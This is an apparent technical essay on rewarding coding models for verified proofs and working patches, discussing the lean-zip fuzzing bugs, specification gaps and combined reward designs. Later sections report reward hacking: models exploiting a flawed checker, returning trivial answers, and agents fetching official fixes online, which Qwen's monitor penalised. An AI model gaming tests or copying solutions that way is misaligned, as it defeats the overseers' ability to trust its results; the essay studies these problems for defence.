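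A strong language model can write a patch that matches its verified model program. When Claude Opus 4.8 received a correct specification, its patches passed the hidden tests on 95.1% of the 500 issues, averaged over three verifiers. On 94.2% of the issues, the verifier also accepted its model program, and a panel of language-model judges agreed that the program and the patch matched.

### Training on the proof and the patch together

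Ma and colleagues trained their 35-billion-parameter model to deliver both. The agent receives the issue report, the frozen Nagini specification and a shell in the project's repository, and has 24 turns. Each submission contains a Nagini program with its proof, scored by the graded reward described earlier, and a patch, scored by the project's own tests:

$$s_{\text{patch}} = \frac{\text{target tests fixed}}{\text{target tests}} - \frac{\text{other tests broken}}{\text{other tests}} + 3\cdot[\text{all targets fixed, nothing broken}].$$

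The score is at least −0.4, unless the agent submits no patch, in which case it is −0.5. The agent never sees these tests. A script runs them on a fresh copy of the project and discards any edits to test files, packaging or startup code.

The episode's reward is the sum of the two scores. Ma and colleagues made the bonus for resolving the issue larger than the bonus of 2 for a complete proof because the model could already verify most of the programs. Suppose all eight attempts in a group verify and earn 3 points each. If two also resolve the issue and the other six fix half of the target tests, the two total 7 points each and the six total 3.5. The shared 3 points cancel out when GRPO compares the attempts, so the model is trained only on the difference in the patches.

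Ma and colleagues tested the model on 109 held-out issues every five steps. The table shows three of the eight tests for a run with the frozen proof specialist and a run without it.

| Training step | Verified, with specialist | Resolved, with specialist | Verified, without | Resolved, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1% | 59.6% | 84.4% | 62.4% |
| 20 | 88.1% | 67.9% | 87.2% | 68.8% |
| 35 | 87.2% | 72.5% | 89.9% | 63.3% |

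In the run with the specialist, the verification rate rose from 76.1% to a best of 88.1%, and the share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to a best of 72.5%. These two best values come from different checkpoints, so the difference between them is not the gap for any actual model.

At step 35, 95 of the 109 programs verified and 79 of the patches passed. At least 16 of the 30 failed patches therefore came with a verified program, and possibly all 30 did. Among the 95 episodes with a verified program, between 68% and 83% had a working patch. The overall pass rate of 72.5% falls inside that range, so these totals do not show whether a verified model makes a working patch more likely. At the same step in the run without the specialist, at least 29 verified programs came with a failed patch.

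One reason is that Ma and colleagues' reward never compares the verified program with the patch. Each is scored on its own best submission, so the two can come from different submissions. A model could earn full reward with a correct Nagini program and a patch that fixes the issue in some other way, and it gets no reward for using what it proved. A training script could add this comparison by running the verified program and the patched function on the same generated inputs, as *SWE-Proof* did for its reference solutions.

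A patch can also pass the tests and still be wrong. *SWE-Proof* reports that the share of issues counted as solved by Opus 4.8 fell from 85.0% to 58.2% after auditors looked for inputs on which its patches and the official ones behave differently. The paper gives the share of passing patches overturned as 26.8%, but that is the drop in percentage points, and the correct share is 31.5%. Some of the 79 patches that passed in Ma and colleagues' run are probably wrong too.

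### Whether the proof helped the patch

The share of issues resolved rose by 0.29 points per training step with the specialist ($p = 0.0008$), and by 0.05 without it ($p = 0.67$). Ma and colleagues conclude that with the specialist, fixing the repository and proving the specification improve together.

The evidence that the specialist caused this is weaker than the two p-values suggest. The trend was significant in one run and not in the other, but the difference between the two slopes was not itself significant, with a p-value of about 0.08 in a rough test. Averaged over all eight tests, the runs resolved 66.7% and 65.5% of the issues. Their resolve rates differed by less than a point at steps 20 and 25, and the gap opened only in the last two tests. Each test has a standard error of about four points, and there was only one run of each kind.

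It is also unclear how the specialist would help, since it writes only proof annotations for the Nagini program and does not edit the patch. It might leave the agent more turns to work on the repository. Ma and colleagues do not report a run that rewarded the patch alone, which would show whether the proof helps fix the issue. The resolve rate on the training issues rose from 52.7% to 82.4%, but the reward from the tests might account for the whole increase.

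### A verified compression library under attack

A verified program can also fail when no repository is involved. lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used C compression library, that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. De Moura (2026) described it in *Lean*, a set of slides from March, as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

One of its main theorems concerns data smaller than a gigabyte. In outline it is:

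```
decompress (compress data level) = ok data
```

The theorem guarantees that compressing data never loses any of it. It would also hold for a `compress` function that returned its input unchanged, so lean-zip needs further proofs about the compressed format. The theorem also covers only files that `compress` produced, but an attacker can send any file.

In April 2026 the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break the library. The blogger deleted the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the testing would not discover that the code was verified and therefore give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed a target many mutated inputs and watch for crashes. In 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, the fuzzers found no memory errors in the C code that Lean generated from the library, but they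 found two bugs elsewhere.

The first bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. A ZIP file's header gives the number of bytes of compressed data that follow. lean-zip passed that number to the function that reads the file, without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

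The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24 + n$ bytes. With 64-bit arithmetic, the largest possible $n$ is $2^{64}-1$, and the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the rest of the file into them, overwriting the memory after them. A ZIP header could supply that $n$ too, so a check on the header would have blocked both attacks on lean-zip. Other Lean programs would still have been exposed. Lean (2026) fixed the overflow in version 4.29.1, released on 14 April, and the same request now produces an out-of-memory error.

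Some readers objected that the post's title was misleading because neither bug contradicts a theorem. They argued that every proof about lean-zip will still hold after the developers repair the runtime and the archive reader, and that nobody blames a Java program for a fault in the Java runtime. The reply was that a user runs the whole program. If an attacker takes over someone's machine, it doesn't help them to learn that the fault was in the runtime, especially after they were told that the software was proved correct for every possible input.

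The objection is right about the theorems. The reply matters more for a training reward, because a model whose reward comes from the proved functions has no incentive to check a size field in an unproved file. The post compares lean-zip with the earlier case of CompCert, a verified C compiler in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

The testing tools found no crashes or memory errors in the proved code. This is good evidence of memory safety but weaker evidence for the correctness theorems, because a decompressor could return the wrong bytes without causing either kind of failure. Much of the memory safety comes from the language, since Lean requires either a proof that an array index is in range or a check at run time.

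### What specifications leave out

The missing size check in lean-zip is one of several kinds of behaviour that a specification of inputs and outputs does not cover. Speed is another. Dafny accepts this method:

```
function Fib(n: nat): nat {
  if n < 2 then n else Fib(n - 1) + Fib(n - 2)
}

method Compute(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r == Fib(n)
{
  r := Fib(n);
}
```

`Compute(50)` makes about 41 billion calls to `Fib`, since each call makes two more. A loop that remembers the last two numbers needs about 50 steps, but its proof requires invariants. A reward based on the verifier gives both programs the same score, and the slow one is easier to prove, so training would favour it.

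ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a compression format. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the table that drives its decoding, including that the table has the right size and that every entry leads to a valid next state. To complete the proof, the models had to change the code that builds the table, because its imperative style was hard to reason about in Lean. The decompressor is ten times slower than the standard command-line tool. The blogger tried to recover speed by proving optimised machine code equivalent to a Lean function, but this worked only for tiny functions.

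An author can include a running-time limit in the specification, for example by counting steps in a variable that exists only for the proof. This limits the number of steps in the formal model, not the seconds the program takes on a particular machine.

Proofs usually assume unlimited memory. Dafny integers can grow without limit, and a method that builds a list of a trillion elements verifies as easily as one that builds a list of ten.

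Side effects are what a program does besides returning a result, such as writing a file or sending a message. Dafny makes a method declare which existing objects it may change, but by default any method can print to the screen without declaring it in its contract. *SWE-Proof* tried its method on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, and could not specify 22 of them with any of its three verifiers. Most of the 22 tasks only renamed or moved code. The others changed function signatures, internal data structures or side effects, which preconditions and postconditions about values could not capture.

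Even a specification that covers side effects has to be updated as the software changes. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that many changes to ordinary software also change its formal specification, for example by adding a side effect, whereas a mathematician repairing a proof keeps the theorem fixed.

Specifications often use a precondition to avoid specifying error handling. Verified callers have to meet it, but a Python script can still pass an unsorted array to a compiled binary search, and the proof then guarantees nothing about the result. Dafny's `expect` statement can guard against this. The verifier assumes the condition is true, and the compiled program checks it at runtime and halts if it fails. A specification could instead state what the program should return for bad input, but someone has to anticipate each kind of bad input.

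### Rewards that add tests to proofs

Tests complement a proof because they run the compiled program on a real machine. A slow program fails a timed test, and lean-zip's archive reader fails a test that uses a false header. The question for training is how to combine test results with proofs.

Ma and colleagues add the rewards for the proof and the working patch, so a model can earn credit for either one without the other. Multiplying them rewards only attempts that succeed at both. For coding agents that optimise a library, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) defines the reward as $c \cdot v$, where $c$ is 1 if the library's outputs are still correct and $v$ is 1 if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. It checks correctness with tests, but a verifier could be used instead.

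Suppose four of eight attempts at the Fibonacci task verify, but only one uses the fast loop. With verification alone, each of the four gets an advantage of +1. With the product, the fast program gets +2.65 and the three slow ones get −0.38, the same as the programs that failed to verify. The product also makes successes rarer, and their rarity was already the main difficulty with a binary verifier reward. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models on measured speed, argues that most reinforcement learning for code only separates correct programs from incorrect ones and leaves efficiency to be measured afterwards.

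Some properties are hard to write as a formula or a test. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiplied a pass-or-fail test reward by a second network's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. The second network learns alongside the model, from human solutions and the model's own passing attempts. The method uses no formal proofs. On a set of buggy contest programs, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the model's fixes were about as small as human ones. A model trained on tests alone reached similar accuracy but rewrote whole programs despite explicit instructions not to.

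Damani and colleagues also trained models on a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checker. With the combined reward, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, while the model trained on the checker alone ended up exploiting the flaw. A similar signal might have discouraged the cowbell program that returned zero, since people seldom submit such an answer. But this approach would need human solutions to every kind of task, and resemblance to human code is a poor measure of quality once the model writes better code than the people it imitates.

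In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team monitored how the agent worked as well as what it submitted. They first used a language-model judge to remove tasks whose tests did not match their instructions. During training on the remaining tasks, a monitor checked each attempt's commands, file accesses and network requests, and penalised suspicious ones, such as opening the official fix online. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution made up 4.3% of the total but passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list.

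| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total in the last row, which is the sum of the other two, fell by almost eight points, so anyone who judged the two models by test results would have picked the worse one. The monitor that supplied the penalties also decided which passes were clean, so a pass that used a shortcut missing from its list would be counted as clean in the first row. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, and that developers have to keep updating the checks.

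The verifier needs less of this updating than a test suite, because a stronger model cannot find an input that a valid proof missed. The list of escape hatches, the specifications and the tests around the proof still need updating. A proof can't replace the monitor, since a patch copied from the project's website verifies just as well as one the model worked out.
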